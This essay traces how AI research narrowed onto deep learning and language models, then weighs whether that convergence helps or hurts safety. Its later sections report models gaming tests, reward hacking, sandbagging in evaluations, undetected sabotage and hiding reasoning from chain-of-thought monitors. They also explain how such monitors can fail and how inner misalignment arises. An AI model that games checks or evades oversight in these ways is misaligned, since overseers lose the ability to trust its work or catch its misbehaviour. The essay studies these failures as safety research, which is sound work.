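For the next two decades no method was far ahead, because data were scarce and computers were slow. Koch and Peterson describe a series of fashions. In the 1980s and early 1990s many researchers favored decision trees, which classify a case by asking one simple question after another, and Bayesian networks, which represent causes and effects as a diagram with probabilities attached. People could interpret both. In the mid-1990s support vector machines became popular. They separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and came with mathematical guarantees. In the 2000s Bayesian models whose complexity grows with the amount of data became serious competitors.

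Accuracy mattered most, but researchers had other standards too. Papers often included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that learned from little data. Under Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, a program had to get its error below some small ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and the data and computing it needed had to stay manageable as ε and δ shrank. Standards like these gave researchers a reason to keep working on a method that was slightly less accurate but needed less data or computing, or was easier to understand.

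Neural networks did poorly on most of these standards. Training them took trial and error, was slow on ordinary processors, and wasn't guaranteed to find the best weights. Support vector machines also looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time, so most researchers turned to them. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) calls this choice locally rational but misleading, and points to a similar delay in machine translation, where researchers had tried neural networks by 1997 but statistical systems stayed ahead until the 2010s. Benchmarks rank methods on the data and computers of the day, so they are a poor guide to which method will gain most from more of both.

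### AlexNet and the turn to scale

By 2012 there was much more data and computing power. ImageNet, a new image benchmark, had 1.3 million pictures that low-paid online workers had labelled with the objects in them. Andrew Ng and his students had shown in 2007 that graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games, could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. Each unit in a layer computes its own weighted sum of the same inputs, so a chip with many simple processors can work out the sums at the same time.

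AlexNet, a network trained on GPUs, won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. According to Koch and Peterson, its design was nearly identical to that of LeCun's 1989 network, but it had 60 million weights instead of about 10,000. Researchers concluded that they could raise benchmark scores by building larger networks and training them on more data.

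Labelling data by hand would have limited this strategy. In 2013 a group at Google showed that a network can learn useful things about language by predicting words in ordinary text, which needs no labels. In 2017 another Google group introduced the Transformer, a network design in which every word in a passage can draw on every other word. Doubling the length of the passage roughly quadruples the computing needed. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared the networks of 1989 and 2012 with current ones and found that little had changed except their size.

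Large technology companies were best able to pay for all this. Google started the Google Brain lab in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook hired LeCun in 2013. Koch and Peterson estimate that in 2022 the American government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation was the "path of least resistance", because it guaranteed some improvement, while nobody could plan an intellectual breakthrough. Companies and leading universities also came to supply most of the benchmarks. A researcher who had examined about 400 institutions told AIhub that roughly 12 of them had created the datasets behind at least half of all dataset use in machine learning.

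The older standards lost influence. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy while accepting an award for work on methods they could analyse mathematically. LeCun replied that avoiding a working method because no theory explains it yet is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. This may be good advice for improving accuracy, but it is less reassuring if the goal is to predict how a system will behave in untested situations. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts many of the complaints about benchmarks but still calls ImageNet inseparable from the deep learning revolution.

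### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Whether deep learning deserved to win affects how much we should expect from the alternatives. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that it did. He claims that over 70 years of research "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers usually plan for the computers they have, and building in their own knowledge of a problem helps them in the short term. But computing keeps getting cheaper, the hand-built systems level off, and methods based on search or learning overtake them. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, computer vision and speech recognition. (He dates DARPA's speech contest to the 1970s, whereas Koch and Peterson put the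 first benchmark contest in 1987.)

Sutton's argument explains well why hand-written knowledge lost, but less well why neural networks won. Search had been central to symbolic AI since the Logic Theorist, so the chess result was partly a success for symbolic methods. Evolutionary computation is also a general method that can use almost any amount of computing. Gradient descent has an advantage over it in large networks, but that is a separate argument.

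In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) gives luck a larger role. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Most of the components of deep learning existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at multiplying large matrices because they handled instructions one at a time and fetched data from memory through a single channel. Several of the specialised machines of that period, such as the Connection Machine, were designed for logic programming. GPUs later turned out to suit neural networks, though they were not designed for them. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

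Symbolic AI had benefited from similar luck. LISP and Prolog, the standard AI programming languages until the mid-1990s, were well suited to logic but awkward for neural networks, and Hooker doubts that we can separate the long popularity of symbolic methods from this fit. She gives capsule networks as a more recent example of a possible loser. They were designed to better handle rotated objects and the way parts make up a whole. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's deep learning chips.

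Sutton treats computation as a single quantity that any general method can use, while Hooker stresses that a chip runs some kinds of computation much more efficiently than others. An experiment could distinguish between the two accounts. Researchers would give a rival method chips and software that suit it as well as GPUs suit neural networks, then gradually increase the data and computing used by both. They would plot accuracy against the number of operations, because measuring against time or money would favour whichever method had the better chips. If the rival levelled off while the network kept improving, that would support Sutton. If the rival improved as much as the network, neural networks' victory in 2012 would look more like luck. But Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and she accepts that it is hard to know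 how an idea would have done on different hardware.

The existing evidence doesn't cleanly separate luck with hardware from the merits of neural networks. Koch and Peterson state that other families of methods could not exploit GPUs or larger datasets as much as neural networks could. The trouble with GPUs could be bad luck. Benefiting less from more data seems more like a weakness of the method, although unsuitable chips also slow training on large datasets. Capsule networks show that hardware can hold an idea back, but not that the idea would otherwise have won. Luck probably explains the timing of neural networks' success, since they had to wait decades for a suitable chip. It explains less well why making them larger kept working for years in images, speech and text.

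Chips at first suited neural networks by accident, but since 2012 manufacturers have started designing them for deep learning. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that optimising hardware for Transformers could disadvantage other designs such as text diffusion, which refines a whole noisy draft instead of writing one word after another. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful and recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, to create demand for them. Lotfi and colleagues add that an established method benefits from years of tuning, and a new method needs the same tuning before the two can be compared fairly. So even if deep learning won on merit in 2012, a poor score for a more transparent rival today is only weak evidence that it could never catch up.

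### Counting papers by method

Koch and Peterson studied how far deep learning had displaced other approaches to AI. They interviewed 45 people from government, universities and companies, and analysed about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading conferences. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords from five approaches, then used a statistical model to estimate how many papers on each approach appeared over time and to identify when the rate clearly changed.

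Publications on neural networks surge from 2013, while those on the other methods stay roughly flat and so make up a shrinking share of the growing field. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop.

Koch and Peterson's chart shows a narrowing within machine learning, but it is a poor guide to what happened to symbolic and evolutionary AI. Their sample excludes journals, and its 14 conferences include several on vision and language but none devoted to evolutionary computation or knowledge representation. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, found that journal articles give more space to expert systems and fuzzy logic (a form of logic in which statements can be partly true), and conference papers to deep learning. In their larger sample, genetic algorithms kept a fairly stable share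 of research. Koch and Peterson's choice of sources can't fully explain the shift they found, which is too abrupt, but it probably exaggerates how completely other methods disappeared.

A revised version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, keeps the claim of a monoculture and describes benchmarks and deep learning as symbiotic. Benchmarks reward accuracy, the measure on which large networks do best. Because the networks are opaque, they are harder to judge in any other way, so reviewers rely on benchmarks even more.

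### Measuring diversity

Counts of papers show which methods are growing, but not how diverse the field is as a whole. One way to measure that is the Rao-Stirling index,

D = Σ d_ij · p_i · p_j

where p_i and p_j are the shares of two different categories, d_ij is the distance between them, and the sum counts every pair in both orders. The index is high if research is spread evenly over categories that are far apart. Suppose that all distances are 1 and that the categories are the three approaches to AI. The shares below are invented.

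| | Symbolic | Connectionist | Evolutionary | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed field | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Concentrated field | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.265 |

For the mixed field, the sum is 2·(0.5·0.3 + 0.5·0.2 + 0.3·0.2) = 0.62. With all distances equal to 1, this is the probability that two papers drawn at random use different approaches. If we treated connectionist and evolutionary research as closely related and set the distance between them to 0.5, the index would drop to 0.56, even though the mix of papers had not changed.

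Klinger and colleagues applied this index to topics. They started from 1.84 million preprints dated up to August 2020 (papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review) and identified roughly 100,000 as AI research. They then used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same abstracts, to produce 750 topics, and dropped 193 that were too generic or hard to interpret. Topics that often occur in the same paper count as close.

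They used two other measures. Balance measures only how evenly research is spread over the topics. Weitzman's measure adds up the distances in a family tree of the topics but doesn't account for how much research each topic gets, so it would give the mixed and concentrated fields in the table the same score.

Balance and the Rao-Stirling index both rise strongly after 2012 and then stagnate from 2017. Weitzman's measure grows more smoothly and levels off earlier. The same general pattern appeared when Klinger and colleagues selected papers differently, used another topic model, or took the same number of papers from each year. Some versions of the analysis show a decline at the end, but most of the evidence indicates that diversity stopped growing, a weaker result than the "narrowing" in the paper's title.

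### Companies and the direction of research

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with and without an author from a company. They drew 30 random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, and the research involving companies was less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as language, vision, online advertising and the hardware for deep learning. They did less work on health, on law and ethics, and on swarm optimisation, a relative of evolutionary computation.

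The regression meant to confirm this is much less convincing. It covers 188 organisations over three years and estimates how being a company relates to diversity, allowing for the number of papers published. The results table gives 18 estimates for company status, all marked with at least one star. One star is supposed to mean p < 0.1, which requires a t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of at least about 1.65 in either direction. Nine of the 18 have t-values between -1 and 1, so their stars must be mistakes.

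Half of the 18 estimates come from models that give each organisation its own constant. A company in 2018 is normally still a company in 2020, so these constants should absorb the whole effect of company status. Of the nine estimates without them, four pass the 10% threshold, and all four suggest that companies are less diverse. The random samples also suggest this, and they deserve more trust than these estimates.

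Companies took part in fewer than a fifth of the papers, and that share had not risen much in recent years, so they could not have changed the field just by publishing more. But they may have influenced what others worked on. Papers involving companies received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for the rest, and the ratio stayed at about two to one after the researchers controlled for topic and year. About 60% of company papers had a university co-author. Some of the most prominent American universities, including Stanford and MIT, also had narrow research profiles.

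None of this shows that companies caused the change, as the OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* acknowledges in its summary of the study. The OECD paper also raises the possibility that concentration keeps researchers from wasting effort on dead ends. Economists have models of why a field might still explore too few alternatives, but Klinger and colleagues did not measure the harm from any loss of diversity.

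### Fewer methods, more topics

Koch and Peterson find that research concentrated on neural networks from 2013, while Klinger and colleagues find that topics became more diverse until 2017. The two studies can both be right if researchers applied one method to more and more subjects. Suppose a field begins with 60% of its papers on speech and 40% on vision, and later divides them equally among speech, vision, translation, proteins and weather. Its methods, meanwhile, shift from the mixed to the concentrated shares in the table above. With all distances equal to 1, topic diversity rises from 0.48 to 0.80 while method diversity falls from 0.62 to 0.265. A weakness of neural networks would then affect five subjects instead of two.

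A topic model can add to this effect. Klinger and colleagues' topics include recurrent networks, deep reinforcement learning and attacks that fool neural networks. As deep learning divides into specialities like these, the index can rise even if nobody works on anything outside deep learning.

The timing of the change in topics is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues sorted 494,311 conference and journal papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. They measured inequality between topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all topics have the same share and approaches 1 if one topic accounts for nearly everything. Inequality fell until around 2012 and then rose. They see this as support for earlier evidence of narrowing, but in their data topics became more concentrated in the same years that Klinger and colleagues found growing diversity.

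The difference may come from the kinds of papers they used. Of the AI preprints in Klinger and colleagues' data, 94% date from after 2012. If researchers from more branches of AI started posting preprints in those years, the collection would have become more diverse even if the field had not. Sampling an equal number of papers from each year does not correct for a change in who was posting. Zhou and colleagues' sample goes back further and depends less on who posts preprints, so their earlier turning point deserves at least as much weight. Both studies find that topic diversity had stopped growing by the late 2010s.

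### Since 2021

No comparable diversity index seems to exist for 2021 to 2026. Lotfi and colleagues (2026) still cite Klinger and colleagues, whose data end in August 2020, for the claim that AI research has narrowed.

More recent studies do count topics. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 80,814 papers from five large conferences between 2017 and 2025. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year, less than 4% of the total, had a keyword containing "language model". In 2025, 3,720 papers did, or about 19%. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 papers from 2020 to 2025. It also finds rapid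 growth in work on language models, while work on machine translation and graph neural networks (networks for data made up of linked items) is flat or falling.

These numbers show that researchers have crowded into a few subjects, but they cannot replace an index. If all distances equal 1, a topic with 19% of the papers lowers the index by only about 0.036 (its share squared), and how the other 81% are spread across topics matters much more. Language models and diffusion models are both forms of deep learning, so their growth mostly shows researchers moving between topics within it. To find out whether methods have narrowed further, someone would have to record each paper's method and calculate the index from that.

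## The case that convergence makes safety easier

If most developers build the same kind of system, safety researchers know what to study. Other arguments for welcoming convergence depend on that system being the large language model. Such a model learns from human writing, it can reason in written words, researchers can run quick experiments on small versions of it, and training a leading one takes thousands of scarce chips. These are reasons to think alignment is easier than it would otherwise be, and several of the people who give them expect it to remain hard.

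### A system to study in advance

Early writing on the alignment of advanced AI mostly assumed symbolic AI or older kinds of machine learning. Nobody had built the powerful systems it described, so researchers could reason about them but not test them. In 2016 several groups turned to the machine learning of the time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five practical research problems about accidents, such as how to keep a system from causing side effects while it pursues its objective. Taylor (2016), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long warned about advanced AI, explored eight research areas for aligning learning systems much more capable than those that existed then.

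Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, made the general argument in the same year. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for artificial general intelligence that could replicate human behaviour and be built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%, which was high enough to make it the main subject of alignment research. He argued that if powerful AI came soon, it would more likely be prosaic, and early safety work would matter most. If it came later and in another form, it would probably still use many of the same techniques.

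Christiano also argued against waiting until the details were clear. Suppose that every possible design needs a completely different solution, and that the most likely design has probability p. A researcher who bets on that design will be right with probability p, so knowing the design in advance would make the work at most 1/p times as productive. This formula also gives a rough idea of how much convergence helps. If convergence raises p from 0.2 to 0.8, the maximum gain from knowing the design in advance falls from a factor of 5 to a factor of 1.25.

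Christiano wrote that developers could train a system to maximise a score that a computer can easily calculate, but that nobody knew how to make one pursue what people want. Still, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he expects prosaic AI to be less hard to align than MIRI does. Some researchers at MIRI believed that aligning it was probably infeasible, and that people would first have to understand intelligence much more deeply. If they are right, convergence has let researchers start early on a problem they probably cannot solve. Christiano replied that nobody had a rigorous argument that aligning prosaic AI was infeasible, and that strong evidence of this would be worth having because it might persuade developers to change course. His reply gives a good reason to do the research, but it does not show that the research is likely to succeed.

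Training methods have also changed since 2016. Christiano expected developers to train prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. Today's language models first learn to predict human text, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. His argument still holds, since he thought such details mattered little for the early work, but the change may have mattered a great deal for safety.

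### Human concepts come with the data

MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk by Nate Soares, illustrates the older problem with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose a designer writes a goal that is worth 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and the machine maximises the expected value. When the machine is 99% sure that the cauldron is full, adding another bucket might make it 99.9% sure, which would raise the expected value from 0.99 to 0.999. Flooding the floor doesn't lower that value, because the goal doesn't include the state of the floor. Soares said the problem was that the goal left out many other things Mickey cared about. In a symbolic system, someone would have to write them all down.

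A person can ask a language model to fill the cauldron, and it will usually take the unstated wishes into account. Matthew Barnett drew a broader conclusion from this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an average person, and would give its judgment when asked. Designers could therefore use such a model as the function for judging outcomes that they had never managed to write by hand. A machine that understood human values but lied about them, or kept silent, would not serve this purpose. Barnett accepted that getting an AI to care about the function's judgments was a separate problem.

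Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky think that separate problem is the hard part. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of ChatGPT, which seems to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication and yet has talked some of them out of it. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda made the same point with evolution. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this has not turned them against contraception.

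In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the comparison with evolution overlooks a difference. Evolution could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because early humans had no such concept. A language model learns concepts like honesty and helpfulness early in training, before developers try to shape its behaviour, which makes it likelier that these concepts end up guiding what it does. Carlsmith grants that a system can know a concept without acting on it, and he finds it plausible that current models have rather alien motives. But he thinks an AI can be safe without sharing all our values, as long as it follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power. Slightly odd motives might be enough for that, just as an image classifier can be reliable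 in practice although it makes some mistakes no person would. Yudkowsky and Soares expect attempts to build such an AI to fail too.

As Carlsmith says, if bad behaviour in current models is evidence against his view, good behaviour is some evidence for it. Current models show plenty of both. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to solve. A model that can write software can presumably explain why its user wouldn't want a faked result. Convergence on language models has made it much easier to tell a machine what we want, which would have been a large part of a symbolic designer's work, but it has done less to make the machine do what it has been told.

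This benefit comes from training on text, so it does not extend to deep learning in general. A network that learned only by playing a board game against itself would have no concept of honesty to build on.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. The developer can then block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations jointly recommended the method in 2025. It is attractive partly because researchers cannot yet explain a network from its internal workings dependably enough to oversee AI agents that way.

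*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring can work. One is that a Transformer sometimes has to write out its intermediate reasoning. Information moves through its layers in one direction, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text the model has written. If a model has 100 layers and each performs one step, a plan of 5,000 steps, each dependent on the one before, takes at least 50 passes through the layers. Intermediate results must therefore go through the text at least 49 times.

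The other reason is that models often write down their reasoning out of habit, even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. The reasoning can be this frank because developers usually reward reasoning models only for their final answers, so only the answers have to look good to a grader.

Neither reason guarantees safety. A model could give words private meanings, although its training on human language makes this less likely. It could also write down harmless reasoning and do the rest internally, and some harmful acts may take little reasoning at all. Korbak and colleagues describe four developments that could make monitoring less effective:

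- More reinforcement learning could cause the reasoning to drift away from readable English, since only the answer earns a reward.
- Developers could train the reasoning itself, for example to be shorter or less offensive, and so make it a less faithful record.
- Training the answers to look good could have a similar effect on the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.
- New designs could let a model do more of its reasoning in vectors, without putting it into words.

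By September 2026 there was evidence that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the new model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and suggests that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. If so, models are becoming less likely to think out loud by default but still need to do so on the hardest tasks.

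OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, a model that writes less incriminating reasoning will receive fewer of them without behaving any better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

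Model designs are changing too. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers several times before writing each word. If the model in the example above looped ten times, it could complete 5,000 steps in five passes and would write intermediate results in the text only four times. The experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

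*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) examines what it would take to base a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, on chain-of-thought monitoring. It concludes that the most advanced AIs would have to "keep looking like LLMs", possibly with a second model to translate whatever people can no longer read. This advantage could therefore disappear even if the whole field kept using deep learning, because it also requires developers to stay with a specific way of reasoning even when another is more efficient.

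### Experiments that machines can run

Because small and large language models have similar designs, a researcher can try a safety method on a small one in under an hour. AI agents can then take over much of the trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten common failures and, for each, a target model with about two to seven billion weights.

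Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. A monitor checked the code, and the agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could read it. The agents could not use a stronger model to generate training data, and they never saw the test questions.

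The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves,

c = (s − b)/(1 − b)

where b is the target model's score before training, s is its score afterwards and 1 is a perfect score. A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 gives c = 0.8. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues combined with a geometric mean so that a method could not do well by neglecting one of them. Values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of only 0.43. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

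| Failure | What the model does | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it privately "knows" is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect the content | 60% |
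| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been told about, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they helped in almost every case. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

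For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that the sample may not have included the strongest alignment researchers. They treat the result as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

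A second experiment came closer to how developers might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

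The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. The agents also tended to settle on one idea. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on the same published technique. Scores had no clear relation to how varied the ideas were, so this narrowness did no visible harm here, but it could matter for failures that existing research has overlooked.

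Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that success on such tasks will extend to the most important ones. Many parts of alignment research have no clear test of success, and people make systematic errors in judging them. One such part is deciding what a laboratory result implies about a powerful system in a situation where it could do serious harm, since nobody can safely run that experiment. Training agents to win human approval makes this worse, because it removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

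Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose ten studies all find a system safe, and each has a 10% chance of missing a real danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared mistaken assumption makes them all miss it, the overall chance is at least 5%. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions. In most sciences later work would expose the error, but here the first sign could be a dangerous system already in use.

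Chen and colleagues avoid this objection without answering it, because they chose tasks where a benchmark measures whether a method works. They say their results may not apply to research that is hard to check, and they did not test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also expect progress to slow when failures appear only after days of work, because each experiment will take much longer. In an earlier automated-research study, Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Designing evaluations still depends on human judgement, and the agents' output can make that judgement harder. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a report on three projects at Arcadia Impact, describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy changes, which often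 left researchers with false impressions.

So far, convergence has made it faster to fix failures that someone already knows how to measure. This is valuable even if convergence helps in no other way, because those failures affect people now and the time saved could go to harder questions. But a developer might mistake a long list of improved scores for an answer to those harder questions.

### Something for governments to count

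A government that wants to regulate advanced AI has to find out who is building it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes starting with the chips, for four reasons. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, which makes its data centre hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a buyer far more easily than it can restrict data or an algorithm. People can measure and report how much computing a project uses. And a few companies dominate key steps in chipmaking, so there are few places to monitor. Governments could also use chips to influence which systems get built.

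Officials can count the specialised hardware used for deep learning because the approach needs so much of it. They would have had nothing comparable to count for an expert system like MYCIN, with its 600 rules.

However, the amount of computing used to train a system is a poor measure of what it can do, and it becomes a worse measure as methods improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, rates models on an index that combines many benchmarks. The table below compares these ratings with Epoch AI's estimates of the arithmetic operations used in training.

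| Model | Released | Training operations | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 using just over a quarter of the training computation. It roughly matches Grok 4 using about 1/86 as much, if the estimate of Grok 4's computation is right. A rule that applied only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations would have covered GPT-4 but missed Kimi K2.5. Governments could lower the threshold every year, but would then have to watch more and more projects.

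These three models do not isolate the effect of better algorithms, because developers may also have used better data or trained a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A small model trained this way depends on a large training run that a government could have counted, so monitoring the biggest projects would still show where new capabilities first appear.

Limiting the spread of trained models is harder, because some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify the model without repeating the training. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index, and that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions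 developers are less likely to have seen, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applies to Epoch's estimate, a government that spots a new capability in a large training run has up to about eight months before a model with similar abilities is free to download.

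## The case that convergence makes safety harder

Some researchers think the field has settled on the approach least suited to assurance, meaning justified confidence in how a system will behave before anyone relies on it. They point out that training produces a network that scores well, but nobody chooses how it does so, and nobody can yet reliably work it out from the weights. If these critics are right, fast experiments and readable reasoning help researchers patch a kind of system that developers should not be making more powerful.

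### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares title one chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted" because training sets a language model's billions of weights and no engineer chooses them. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* add that AIs are code running on computers, yet violate many assumptions people make about handcrafted software. If MYCIN gave bad advice, someone could look for the faulty rule and rewrite it, whereas a language model's developer changes the training data or the rewards, trains the model some more and tests whether the problem has gone away.

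Yudkowsky and Soares conclude, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, that a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth. To do that, the system would need not just opacity but harmful goals and enough power to act on them. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* disputes the claim that it would have enough power, arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares's book greatly underestimates how easily people could stay in control. It also reports that many people in the industry accept the claim about power but think developers can give an AI good goals. Someone who rejects the book's forecast can still be uneasy that nobody wrote down the system's goals.

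Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, has warned for years about machines that pursue an objective their designers stated badly. He thinks language models add a difficulty, because a system that learns to imitate people may pick up goals from them that nobody specified, leaving its designers with no stated objective to correct.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind makes a more measured case in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. He points out that aeronautical engineers test designs that a well-understood theory already constrains, whereas deep learning researchers use testing in place of such a theory. Developers can optimise a system for the same measures they use to judge it, so scores rise without anyone finding out why. More data and computing usually help too, which leaves less reason to look for an explanation. Researchers can estimate a large network's final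 loss from smaller training runs, but they have no general way to tell which inputs differ enough from the training data to make the network fail.

This works well for building more capable systems, because a benchmark can show that a system does something. Alignment also concerns what a system must never do, and tests cannot cover every situation in which it might do it. Nguyen therefore thinks alignment depends more on understanding than on performance. He does not claim that networks cannot be understood. Medicine and neuroscience also work with incomplete theories, and he regards deep learning's neglect of explanation as a historical accident that later approaches could reverse.

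### From a good score to the wrong goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) explains how training could produce a system with a goal its developers never intended. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that lower the loss. A trained network could be one too, if it has learned to compare plans and pick the best. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what people want, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the training objective.

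Inner alignment can fail in three steps:

- Training selects for behaviour. Gradient descent adjusts the weights according to how the outputs score, without regard to what the network is aiming at.
- Many goals produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both get full marks.
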